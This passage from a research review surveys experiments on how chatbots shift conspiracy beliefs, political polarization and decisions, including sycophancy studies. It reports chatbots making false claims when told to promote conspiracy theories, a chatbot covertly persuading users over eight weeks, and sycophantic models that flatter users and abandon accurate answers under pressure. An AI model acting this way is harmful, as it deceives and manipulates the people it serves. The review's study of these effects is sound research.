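With the instruction, the model did not argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations and, judging from the overall average, rose by nearly 8 points in the others. Without the instruction, it rose by 11.9 points. By this rough calculation, a little under half of the improvement came from the model not arguing for the theory, and the rest came from its weaker arguments.

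A rise of nearly 8 points from mostly true statements is still substantial. It supports the prediction from Chandra and colleagues' model that selected facts can mislead people even if a chatbot invents nothing. The size of the improvement is less certain than it looks in the table, because the researchers recruited the three GPT-4o samples separately and did not preregister the third experiment. Its participants were also about eleven years younger on average than those in the first two, though age did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed.

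GPT-5.2 behaved as if it were under a truth constraint, even though it wasn't told to be accurate. When instructed to promote a theory, it tried to do so in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5%, and refused in most of the rest. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. These results are evidence that a strong safeguard is possible, but they don't show which company's chatbot is safest now, because all four developers have since released newer models.

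### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Each time, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share the post publicly. Five language models judged whether each post supported or opposed the theory. The researchers counted a post as shared if the participant rated that likelihood above 50.

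Averaged over the four models, debunking reduced the share of people who would post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share who would post against it by 22.2 points. Promotion had much less effect. The share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points after talking to Claude, 8.5 after Grok and 4 after Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. It fell by 20.8 points after talking to GPT-5.2. When the models followed their instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did. The paper also gives a ratio of 28 for all conversations, but GPT-5.2's failure to promote the theories inflates that figure.

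Belief and sharing can diverge because posting is public. Someone whose confidence in a theory rises from 50% to 65% may still keep quiet, since being wrong in public can damage their reputation. If it falls to 35% instead, they may drop a post they were about to share, or post a correction at little risk. Changes in belief and in sharing were moderately correlated, at 0.41 after promotion and 0.34 after debunking. Debunking reduced people's willingness to share the theory even when it did not reduce their belief in it.

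This matters for cascades because people react to what others post, not to private beliefs they cannot see. Suppose every post supporting a rumour reaches four undecided people, and 30% of them write a supporting post of their own. Each post then leads to an average of 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 new ones (the loop gain), so the rumour grows. If half of those people first consult a debunking chatbot that reduces their rate of posting by 24 points, the average rate falls to 18% and the gain to 0.72. The rumour then dies out after about 3.6 posts in total for each original one. If the chatbot instead raises their rate by 9 points, the gain increases to about 1.4. The 30%, the four readers and the half are invented, and the calculation assumes people would post what they say they would. It shows that a chatbot could stop a cascade while leaving many readers' private beliefs almost unchanged.

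However, if a chatbot makes people less willing to post than their beliefs would justify, it hides some of what they privately know, as an information cascade does. Little is lost when the theory is false, as nearly all of these were, but the same caution could stop people who notice a real official cover-up from posting about it.

The difference between belief and sharing could also have arisen because participants knew that researchers would collect their posts, and some may have been reluctant to write in favour of a conspiracy theory for that audience. Costello and colleagues reply that a wish to please the researchers should have affected the belief ratings too, but writing a post that endorses a dubious theory is probably more embarrassing than moving a slider. Studying real posts would settle the question, though an experiment that encouraged people to publish conspiracy theories would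 be hard to defend.

### Recruited participants and assigned conversations

Participants came from paid online survey panels and talked to the chatbot because the study required it. So the experiments measure how a conversation affects people who have one. The effect on a population also depends on who has these conversations, and committed believers may avoid a chatbot that they expect to contradict them. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during the debunking conversation, compared with three in the conversation about pets, which was assigned half as many people. The researchers counted everyone who quit as unchanged, so the reported effects allow for this, but people outside a study can quit more easily.

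The four experiments in which chatbots argued for or against a conspiracy theory excluded people who were already convinced of it, so they can't show whether a chatbot could strengthen a believer's conviction. They also don't settle how easily chatbots persuade the people most likely to consult them, because participants who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

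Rabb and colleagues suggest building debunking chatbots into search engines and social media, where people would come across them without looking for them. Ordinary AI products already debunk some false claims without a researcher's instructions. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories. The AI summaries above search results, which people see without choosing to consult a chatbot, did worse.

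## Experiments on political attitudes after a chatbot conversation

In experiments, chatbots instructed to reduce division made people's political positions less extreme, while chatbots that discussed politics as they normally do left opponents as far apart as before. Disputes over taxes or immigration involve values as well as facts, so it is less clear which way a chatbot should move people than it is with conspiracy theories, most of which are false. A chatbot can also change opinions on these issues without bringing opponents closer together.

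### Ordinary chatbots and deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared ordinary chatbots with deliberative polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. In a deliberative poll, randomly sampled citizens answer a survey, receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the survey again. Hewitt and colleagues treat the resulting change in opinion as a standard for legitimate influence, because people who disagree about taxes can still agree that this process is a fair way to make up one's mind.

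The study used 65 proposals on twelve topics, taken from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Six topics were political, such as taxes, voting rules and energy, and six concerned how chatbots should behave. Each of 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models for about ten minutes, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed their topic, and a control group talked about travel. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1. In the policy discussions, the models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker.

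About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said that the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the others, although part of this movement occurred because people answer inconsistently when asked the same question twice. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it after the chatbot conversations. This association was significant for both sets of proposals and did not appear in the travel group, so the content of the discussions probably caused it.

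The chatbots did not reproduce the polls' effect on polarization.

| Average change, on the 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The spread of opinions was significantly larger after the conversations than before, but the difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.07). The experiment therefore does not establish that chatbots pushed opinions apart. It better supports the weaker conclusion that the chatbots, unlike the polls, did not bring opinions closer together, although Hewitt and colleagues had not planned the comparison between parties.

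The six models had very similar effects, though participants enjoyed some much more than others. Using chatbots from several companies may therefore do little to diversify their influence, just as Spiro's three models offered little protection against shared forecasting errors.

### How the average can move while the spread does not fall

When people learn something that favours one side of a question, average opinion moves towards that side. Whether the two camps also converge depends on who changes their mind. Suppose a proposal has equal numbers of opponents, who rate it 3, and supporters, who rate it 7. Information in its favour narrows the gap only if it raises the opponents' ratings more than the supporters'.

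| Who moves | Opponents | Supporters | Average | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Only opponents, by 1 point | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Everyone, by half a point | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Only supporters, by 1 point | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 5 |

The average rises by half a point in each of the last three rows, so we can't infer how far apart people's views are from a match between the average shifts in chatbot studies and deliberative polls. A deliberative poll makes convergence more likely because everyone gets the same briefing and hears from people who disagree. Participants probably learn most about the side they knew least.

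A conversation with a chatbot starts from the user's own questions. In this experiment, the suggested opening message asked the chatbot to help the participant explore "my own views", which invites the chatbot to develop opinions the participant already has. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may have prevented convergence, but they did not test this.

Opinions can also spread out because undecided people make up their minds. If two people start at 5 and end at 4 and 6, the spread increases but the average stays the same. The tiny change in the partisan gap suggests that most of any increase in spread happened within the parties. For example, with a standard deviation of 3 and a partisan gap of 2, a 0.03-point increase in the gap would explain only about a twentieth of a 0.1-point rise in the standard deviation. Few would call it harmful polarization if opinions spread out because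 more people held a considered view.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots move people towards the models' own political positions. They first compared the answers of 43 models with the positions of American legislators, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall only because their strongly partisan positions on different issues cancelled out. The same model could be further left than committed Democrats on one issue and further right than committed Republicans on another.

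Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss a policy issue with a model. When they gave the model no instruction to argue for a side, they detected no shift towards its position and could rule out the smallest effect they had defined in advance as meaningful. When they told it to argue for one side, opinions moved by more than 10 percentage points relative to the uninstructed conversations.

This is compatible with DeliberationBench, because a conversation can help people change their minds without drawing them towards the model's position. It counts against the simplest version of the convergence argument, in which everybody drifts towards the chatbot's opinions, as in Burn-Murdoch's formula, which moved each simulated user a fifth of the way towards the chatbot's reply. Aldahoul and colleagues also found that people moved less when a model argued against their party. The same argument, given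 to everyone, could therefore widen the gap between the parties.

### Chatbots told to move people to the middle

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, instructed GPT-4o to make people more moderate. In December 2024, a sample of 811 Americans, representative in age, gender, ethnicity and politics, rated how much their government should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win). A randomly chosen group then talked for up to six minutes with a chatbot that tried to move them to 4, which meant keeping support at its current level. Walter gave the chatbot fact-checked arguments to use on each side. The control group discussed Ukraine with a chatbot instructed to validate their opinions and make them more confident.

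Compared with the control chatbot, the persuasive one reduced the average distance from the midpoint by 0.39 points on a 0-to-3 measure, or about 0.42 standard deviations. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58. Most participants did not change their answer, so the average reflects larger changes by a minority. About a month later, 70% of participants answered the question again in a survey that Walter had disguised as an unrelated study, and the effect was still significant.

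The validating control chatbot apparently did not exaggerate this effect by driving people apart, since the gap between liberals and conservatives in the control group stayed the same. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* also found no evidence that chatbots strengthened people's political views. Its chatbots tried either to strengthen or to weaken those views, and the conversations reduced confidence for up to 21 days. A short validating conversation may therefore do little to harden opinions, though weeks of validation could still harden them.

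In August 2025, Walter ran a second experiment on opinions about whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. Some participants talked to GPT-4o, some talked to a person who could earn a dollar by making them more moderate, and some read a page containing the same arguments. Average opinion moved towards the midpoint in all three groups, though not significantly among those who talked to a person. Walter found no significant differences between the groups.

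*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that interactive or personalized AI was little more persuasive than a single generic message. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found conversations with GPT-4o 41% more persuasive than a fixed message, so it is still disputed whether conversation makes AI more persuasive.

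Walter's participants enjoyed talking to the AI more than talking to a person or reading, but enjoyment did not predict whether they changed their minds once Walter accounted for learning and trust. People who reported learning something new, and who trusted the source, became more moderate. Those who heard more arguments from the chatbot became less moderate. These are correlations, but they suggest that a chatbot would be more persuasive if it offered new information without piling on arguments.

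Feelings towards opponents changed less than opinions did. After discussing Ukraine with the persuasive chatbot, people said they understood their opponents better, but they felt no warmer towards them. In the immigration experiment, the AI conversation raised agreement that opponents share one's moral values by 2.9 points out of 100. But when participants could give part of a dollar to someone on the other side, all three groups gave 20 to 25 cents on average. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that messages that moderated opinions had weaker and less consistent effects on "democratic reciprocity", roughly respect for political opponents.

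### The chatbot's manner

A chatbot's manner may have more influence on these feelings than its arguments. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, ran two experiments on a total of 1,035 Americans. Participants gave their opinions on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy, and GPT-4o-mini argued against the most extreme of them. The researchers compared three styles:

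- The unreceptive chatbot was firm and direct and avoided language that signals openness.
- The receptive chatbot hedged its claims, acknowledged the participant's view and avoided flatly contradicting it.
- The listening chatbot was receptive and also practised active listening, mainly by asking questions at the end of its messages.

A control group had a pleasant conversation about firefighters.

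Across both experiments, the unreceptive chatbot made opinions less extreme by 0.28 standard deviations relative to the control group, and the listening chatbot by 0.27, each about 0.3 points on an 11-point scale. The arguments therefore seem to have moved opinions whichever style the chatbot used, although the effect was not significant in the first experiment alone.

The style did change how participants felt about people who disagreed with them. On a feeling thermometer, participants who talked to the listening chatbot were 0.23 standard deviations warmer than the control group and 0.55 warmer than those who talked to the unreceptive chatbot. These figures imply that the unreceptive chatbot left people about 0.3 standard deviations colder than the control conversation about firefighters did. It therefore increased affective polarization, even though it reduced ideological polarization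 by making opinions less extreme. The merely receptive chatbot, which only the first experiment included, avoided this harm but did not make people detectably warmer than the control group.

A calmer tone can spread through a population only if people carry it into their conversations with one another. Participants adopted the listening chatbot's manner while talking to it. They also said they were more willing to talk to a person who disagreed with them than participants who had faced the unreceptive chatbot were. But when Hruschka and Appel asked them to reply to another participant's opinion on a different topic, they wrote no more receptively than anyone else. The manner did not carry over to another person, at least when the topic also changed. The researchers measured everything on the same day, so it is also unclear how long the warmer feelings last.

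Two other experiments reduced hostility or polarization by giving the chatbot a political identity. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), people spent five minutes learning about immigration from a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) compared chatbots that defied expectations, by disagreeing with their own side or agreeing with the other, with chatbots that behaved as expected. Some of the difference could arise because the predictable chatbots increased polarization, much as the listening chatbot looks better when compared with the unreceptive one than with the control group.

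### Why the trials differ from DeliberationBench

The chatbots in the depolarization trials had instructions to argue against each user's side, so conservatives heard liberal arguments and liberals heard conservative ones. This pushes both groups toward the center. A deliberative poll has a similar effect because it brings people who disagree into the same discussion. The ordinary chatbots in DeliberationBench had no instructions to oppose users and could let them steer the conversation.

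The selection of participants and opinions also made moderation easier to find. Walter excluded everybody who began at the midpoint, and Hruschka and Appel chose each person's most extreme opinion, so most of these people had more room to move towards the midpoint than away from it. DeliberationBench included people in the middle, who could increase the spread of opinions by taking a side.

Extreme answers also tend to become milder when people answer a second time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Hruschka and Appel's published averages imply that the control group, who talked about firefighters, moved roughly 0.4 points towards the middle. The arguing chatbots added about another 0.3 points. A study without a control group would have attributed all 0.7 points to the chatbots.

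Random assignment removes this problem from the control-group comparisons in Hruschka and Appel's experiments and Walter's Ukraine experiment. Walter's immigration experiment had no group that went without persuasion, so its before-and-after changes are weaker evidence. Even the people in it whose task was to persuade others moved 0.12 points towards the midpoint.

Success also means something different in each design. Walter's chatbot succeeded when people moved towards keeping aid to Ukraine at its existing level, whether or not that was the best policy. Hewitt and colleagues looked for movement towards informed public opinion, which may lie on one side of the scale. A chatbot can therefore do well by one standard and badly by the other. For example, if the evidence favoured a rating of 6, moving everybody to 4 would reduce polarization but make supporters worse informed.

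### Slow drift through daily use

In all these experiments, people had a single conversation because a researcher asked them to. A chatbot in daily use could influence people gradually, through a slight slant they never notice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

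| | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation came last, so its effect probably had less time to fade, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026) argues similarly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. He cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which AI moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but argues that there is no evidence of comparable persuasion outside such studies.

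The result also makes a large, slow drift less likely. If the covert effect accumulated without fading, it would reach about 0.22 standard deviations after a year, still less than the effect of one open conversation. It would probably fade somewhat, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o kept only 36% to 42% of its effect after a month. If 40% of the accumulated shift survived each eight-week period, the drift would level off at 0.034/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.06 standard deviations.

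A small shift can still matter if a widely used chatbot pushes everyone the same way. At a loop gain of 0.5, a shift of one percentage point would grow to two, enough to decide a close referendum. The covert chatbot in this experiment opposed each person's existing view, so it pushed the two sides in opposite directions, whereas a company that wanted to change the outcome of a vote would push both sides in the same direction.

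The experiment also does not measure the drift in political attitudes that ordinary chatbots may already cause. Its comparison group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, so any effect of normal chatbot behavior, including sycophancy, was present in both groups and canceled out. Measuring that effect would require a group that used no chatbot, or chatbots that differed only in how readily they agreed with the user.

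## Experiments that vary how much the chatbot agrees

Several teams have isolated the effect of sycophancy by comparing versions of the same chatbot that agree with users to different degrees. Versions built to agree made political opinions more extreme and, compared with critical versions, made people in a quarrel less willing to apologize. But in the broadest experiment, ordinary chatbots brought people's choices closer together, even though the chatbots' replies favoured what each person was already inclined to do.

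### Firmer opinions and fewer apologies

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Participants rated their opinion and how certain they were of it before and after a short conversation. In the first experiment, as described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with an unmodified GPT-4o, a version instructed to validate their views, or a version instructed to question them. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

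The validating chatbots made people's opinions 2.7 percentage points more extreme and increased their certainty by 4.0 points, while the questioning chatbots made opinions 2.3 points less extreme and also reduced certainty (Iyer, 2025, *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*). The unmodified GPT-4o did not make opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

These changes are small and come from one short conversation, but the rise in certainty could matter more than its size suggests. In the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, excessive confidence stops new evidence from changing people's beliefs. The validating chatbots also made participants rate themselves further above average in intelligence, empathy and other desirable traits.

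Agreement from a chatbot can also make a quarrel harder to end. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, final version in *Science*, March 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone who had posted a dilemma on a Reddit forum and been judged in the wrong by its members. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with an agreeable or a critical chatbot. The table gives the difference between the agreeable and critical versions on scales from 1 to 7.

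| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies in a warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, replies attributed to a human or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author significantly affected how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The agreeable replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may partly explain their effect.

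In the live experiment, the agreeable chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so the result is relevant to ordinary products. But Cheng and colleagues compared it only with a chatbot that disapproved. They left out a neutral one because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the agreeable chatbot amplified the conflict by making people more stubborn than they would have been without a chatbot, or whether the disapproving one made people more apologetic.

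### When the chatbot supplies all the evidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a puzzle with a correct answer, unlike disputes over gun control or an old quarrel. They told 557 people that a hidden rule governed sets of three numbers, and gave 2-4-6 as an example. Participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another example, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even. The chatbot had five versions, which chose their examples differently.

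| How the chatbot chose examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers, regardless of the person's guess | 29.5% |
| Told to contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Told to validate the person, with no instruction about examples | 11.8% |
| Told to match the guess | 8.4% |
| Unmodified GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

The unmodified chatbot hindered discovery and inflated confidence about as much as the chatbots instructed to be sycophantic. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" and then sees 8-10-12 becomes surer of the guess, although 8-10-12 also fits the true rule. A random set such as 8-2-20 would have shown that the guess was wrong.

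In the random group, 16% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group whose examples matched their guesses. This difference is unlikely to explain the result. If everyone who dropped out of the random group had failed to find the rule, that group's success rate would still have been about 25%.

Batista and Griffiths also show mathematically how such a chatbot could affect a population. Suppose everyone considers rule A 70% likely and rule B 30% likely, so 70% of people guess A and 30% guess B. If the chatbot keeps drawing examples from whichever rule a person guessed, 70% end up almost certain of A and 30% almost certain of B. Average confidence in A is still 70%, so the population as a whole has learned nothing, but it has split into two confident camps. As in the model by Chandra and colleagues, this happens even to people who reason perfectly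 from what they see, because they wrongly assume that the examples are independent of their guess.

In the experiment, participants could not look for examples elsewhere. Outside the laboratory, people usually know something about a question before they ask a chatbot, and the chatbot may tell them something they had overlooked.

### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether sycophantic advice makes people's choices differ more across a wide range of tasks. They took thirty tasks from an existing economics study, so they could not select problems that favoured a particular result. The tasks included sharing money with a stranger, investing in a fund, estimating a tax bill, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

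In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each completed ten of the tasks. After reading about a task, they said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a substantial amount or towards sending little or nothing. The software then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions for that task:

- They made their decision without a chatbot.
- They first spent up to four minutes discussing the decision with an ordinary chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.
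- They discussed it with a more sycophantic version, which had an extra instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

The suggested opening message showed the chatbot which way the participant was leaning. Another language model compared each conversation with a list of arguments for and against each choice. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the usual measures. It raised 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it and, on average, agreed with and flattered participants in all thirty tasks.

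The outcome was the distance between the final choices of people who had started out leaning in opposite directions, measured in standard deviations.

| Condition | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Distance between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot reduced the distance by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed nearly all of this reduction but did not leave people further apart than having no chatbot. The margin of error allows for an average increase of at most about 0.04 standard deviations.

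The two sides moved closer together in 25 of the 30 tasks. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer. The main exception was a question about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, where the ordinary chatbot seemed to push the two sides apart (p = 0.054).

The true effect may be somewhat smaller than 0.22 standard deviations. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so people who changed their minds could only switch to the other option, and even random switches bring the two sides closer. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with participants' confidence in each option, the overall reduction fell to 0.13, from 0.21 in the analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks.

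This result contradicted most experts' predictions. In a survey of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's choices apart in these tasks. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would bring choices together and that sycophancy itself would push them apart.

Participants also guessed what other people had chosen. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, the two sides' guesses were 0.11 standard deviations closer together. These guesses matter for cascades because people often act on what they expect others to do, as in a bank run.

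### Arguments people had not considered

Conlon and Schwardmann propose that a slanted reply can bring people's views closer together because the information in it outweighs the slant. People who lean towards an option have usually thought of the reasons for it and are more likely to have missed the reasons against it, so the few opposing arguments they hear can influence them more than the supporting ones.

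Suppose a user has already thought of 80% of the arguments for her leaning but only 20% of those against it. Of every ten arguments in an ordinary reply, about six support her leaning, but only about one of those is new to her. About four oppose it, and about three of those are new. So although the reply mostly supports her leaning, most of the arguments she learns from it oppose it.

A user may already know most of the arguments on both sides of a familiar political issue. The table compares the two situations by the net number of new arguments per ten in the chatbot's reply.

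| Share of arguments that support the user | User knows 80% of her own side's arguments and 20% of the other side's | User knows 80% of both sides' arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 62% (ordinary chatbot) | 1.8 against her leaning | 0.5 for it |
| 77% (more sycophantic chatbot) | 0.3 against | 1.1 for |
| 100% (completely one-sided chatbot) | 2.0 for | 2.0 for |

The percentages for what users know are invented and were chosen to fit the experiment, so they show how the explanation could work but are not evidence for it.

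The ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer, so it was giving them useful information. The share of supporting arguments was a better predictor of how far apart people ended up than the chatbot's agreement or flattery. Extra thinking time is a less likely explanation, because the effect was no larger in tasks that people spent longer on.

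In Rathje's third experiment, with 1,183 people, agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme opinions than disagreeable ones did when both provided facts. Iyer reports no such difference when neither provided facts. Praise without facts made the conversation more enjoyable but did not noticeably change opinions. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone made no difference. Together, these results suggest that the choice of facts and arguments matters more than how friendly the chatbot sounds.

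However, nobody measured which arguments participants already knew. People who had misunderstood a task at first, and so had more to learn, moved closer together by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for everyone else. This difference fits the explanation but could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

Greater certainty also doesn't prove that people have learned something. The more sycophantic chatbot increased participants' certainty more than the ordinary one did, but apparently reduced their errors less. In Batista and Griffiths's study, people grew more confident without getting any closer to the answer.

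### Issues people have already argued about

Most people have never thought about how to divide three dollars with a stranger when there is a 10% chance that the money will be lost, but many have heard the main arguments about abortion or gun control for years. If the information explanation is right, a chatbot should moderate people's views less on familiar issues like these, and a slanted chatbot could make their opinions more extreme.

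The political experiments broadly fit this prediction. In the invented example, an ordinary chatbot pushes a well-informed user outward about a quarter as strongly as it pulls a less informed user inward. Scaled to the experiment with thirty tasks, the outward push would be about 0.06 standard deviations. Rathje and colleagues could easily have missed an effect this small with about 270 people in each group. An effect of this size would also fit the results of Hewitt and colleagues, whose ordinary chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together.

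Conspiracy theories can be tied to a person's identity, but believers may never have heard the specific evidence against their own version. Chatbots that supplied this evidence substantially reduced belief, even among people whose friends and family shared the theory. This suggests that unfamiliar information can change minds on sensitive subjects too.

Identity could also matter because people may reject a new argument if accepting it would feel disloyal to their side. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may be more polarizing when a choice involves someone's identity or self-image. An experiment could separate the two explanations by first measuring which arguments people know, then comparing familiar and unfamiliar issues that divide the same political groups.

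The chatbots also differed in how sycophantic they were. Rathje's agreeable chatbots had instructions to validate users' opinions, and those that changed opinions presented one-sided facts. Even the more sycophantic chatbot in the thirty tasks devoted almost a quarter of its arguments to the other side. A straight line through the results for that chatbot and the ordinary one crosses from bringing people together to pushing them apart when about 80% of the arguments support the user. Extending the line to 100% implies that a completely one-sided chatbot would push people apart by about 0.24 standard deviations, slightly more than the ordinary chatbot brought them together. This extrapolates well beyond the two averages, but it suggests that the studies conflict less than their titles do.

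The effect of ordinary chatbots remains in dispute. They clearly brought people together in the thirty tasks, had no detectable effect on extremity in Rathje's political conversations, and made people overconfident in the number puzzle. The puzzle least resembles everyday use, because the chatbot controlled all the new evidence and tended to choose examples that fit the person's guess.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one was unmodified, one was mildly sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could have detected only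 large differences. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than those who talked to the unmodified one.

### How much agreement companies supply and users want

The ordinary chatbot's moderating effect would be less reassuring if other products were much more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all 54 were less sycophantic than its more sycophantic version. Sycophancy showed no significant upward or downward trend among the models released since 2024.

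That is good evidence that the experiment did not use unusually honest models. But it covers only first replies, and a model may give way if the user persists. Naveed and Fain tested this by repeatedly challenging GPT-5.4-mini's answers to factual questions. Under pressure, the accuracy-first version was 82% accurate, the unmodified version 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

Companies might still make their chatbots more agreeable if customers wanted that, but the studies seem to conflict on whether they do. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred and chose agreeable chatbots, and thought them unbiased but disagreeable ones highly biased. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated agreeable replies as higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In the thirty tasks, by contrast, people found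 the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although this difference was only marginally significant.

The contradiction largely disappears once the alternatives are compared.

| Study | Alternative to the agreeable chatbot | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | A chatbot that challenged their beliefs | The agreeable one |
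| Cheng and colleagues | A chatbot that disapproved of their conduct | The agreeable one |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot, already somewhat sycophantic | The ordinary one, slightly |
| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary chatbot | No significant difference |
| Naveed and Fain | A chatbot that put accuracy first | The agreeable one, for respect and satisfaction |

People seem to dislike a chatbot that challenges them, but they do not want one that agrees more than current models do. Naveed and Fain compared an unmodified chatbot with an accuracy-first version and two sycophantic versions. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the unmodified one. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the unmodified one on any of these measures. In a second study, 198 people received feedback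 on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly.

This pattern gives companies a reason to keep chatbots as agreeable as they are now, but little reason to make them more so. It therefore supports only part of Brady and Finkel's argument that commercial pressure will make chatbots confirm what users believe. However, these ratings followed short conversations, and people could come to want more agreement after months with the same chatbot.

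The average effect of chatbots also depends on who consults them and about what. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that heavy users are more vulnerable. People who used AI at least once a week moved closer together than less frequent users. Participants could also say whether they preferred to discuss the current task with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later one. They asked for help more often with complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less often with moral ones.

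People often ask chatbots moral and personal questions outside the experiment too. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice. On such questions the chatbot usually gets only one person's account, and if both people in a quarrel consult an agreeable chatbot, each may wait for the other to apologize.

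## Experiments on groups of people connected through AI

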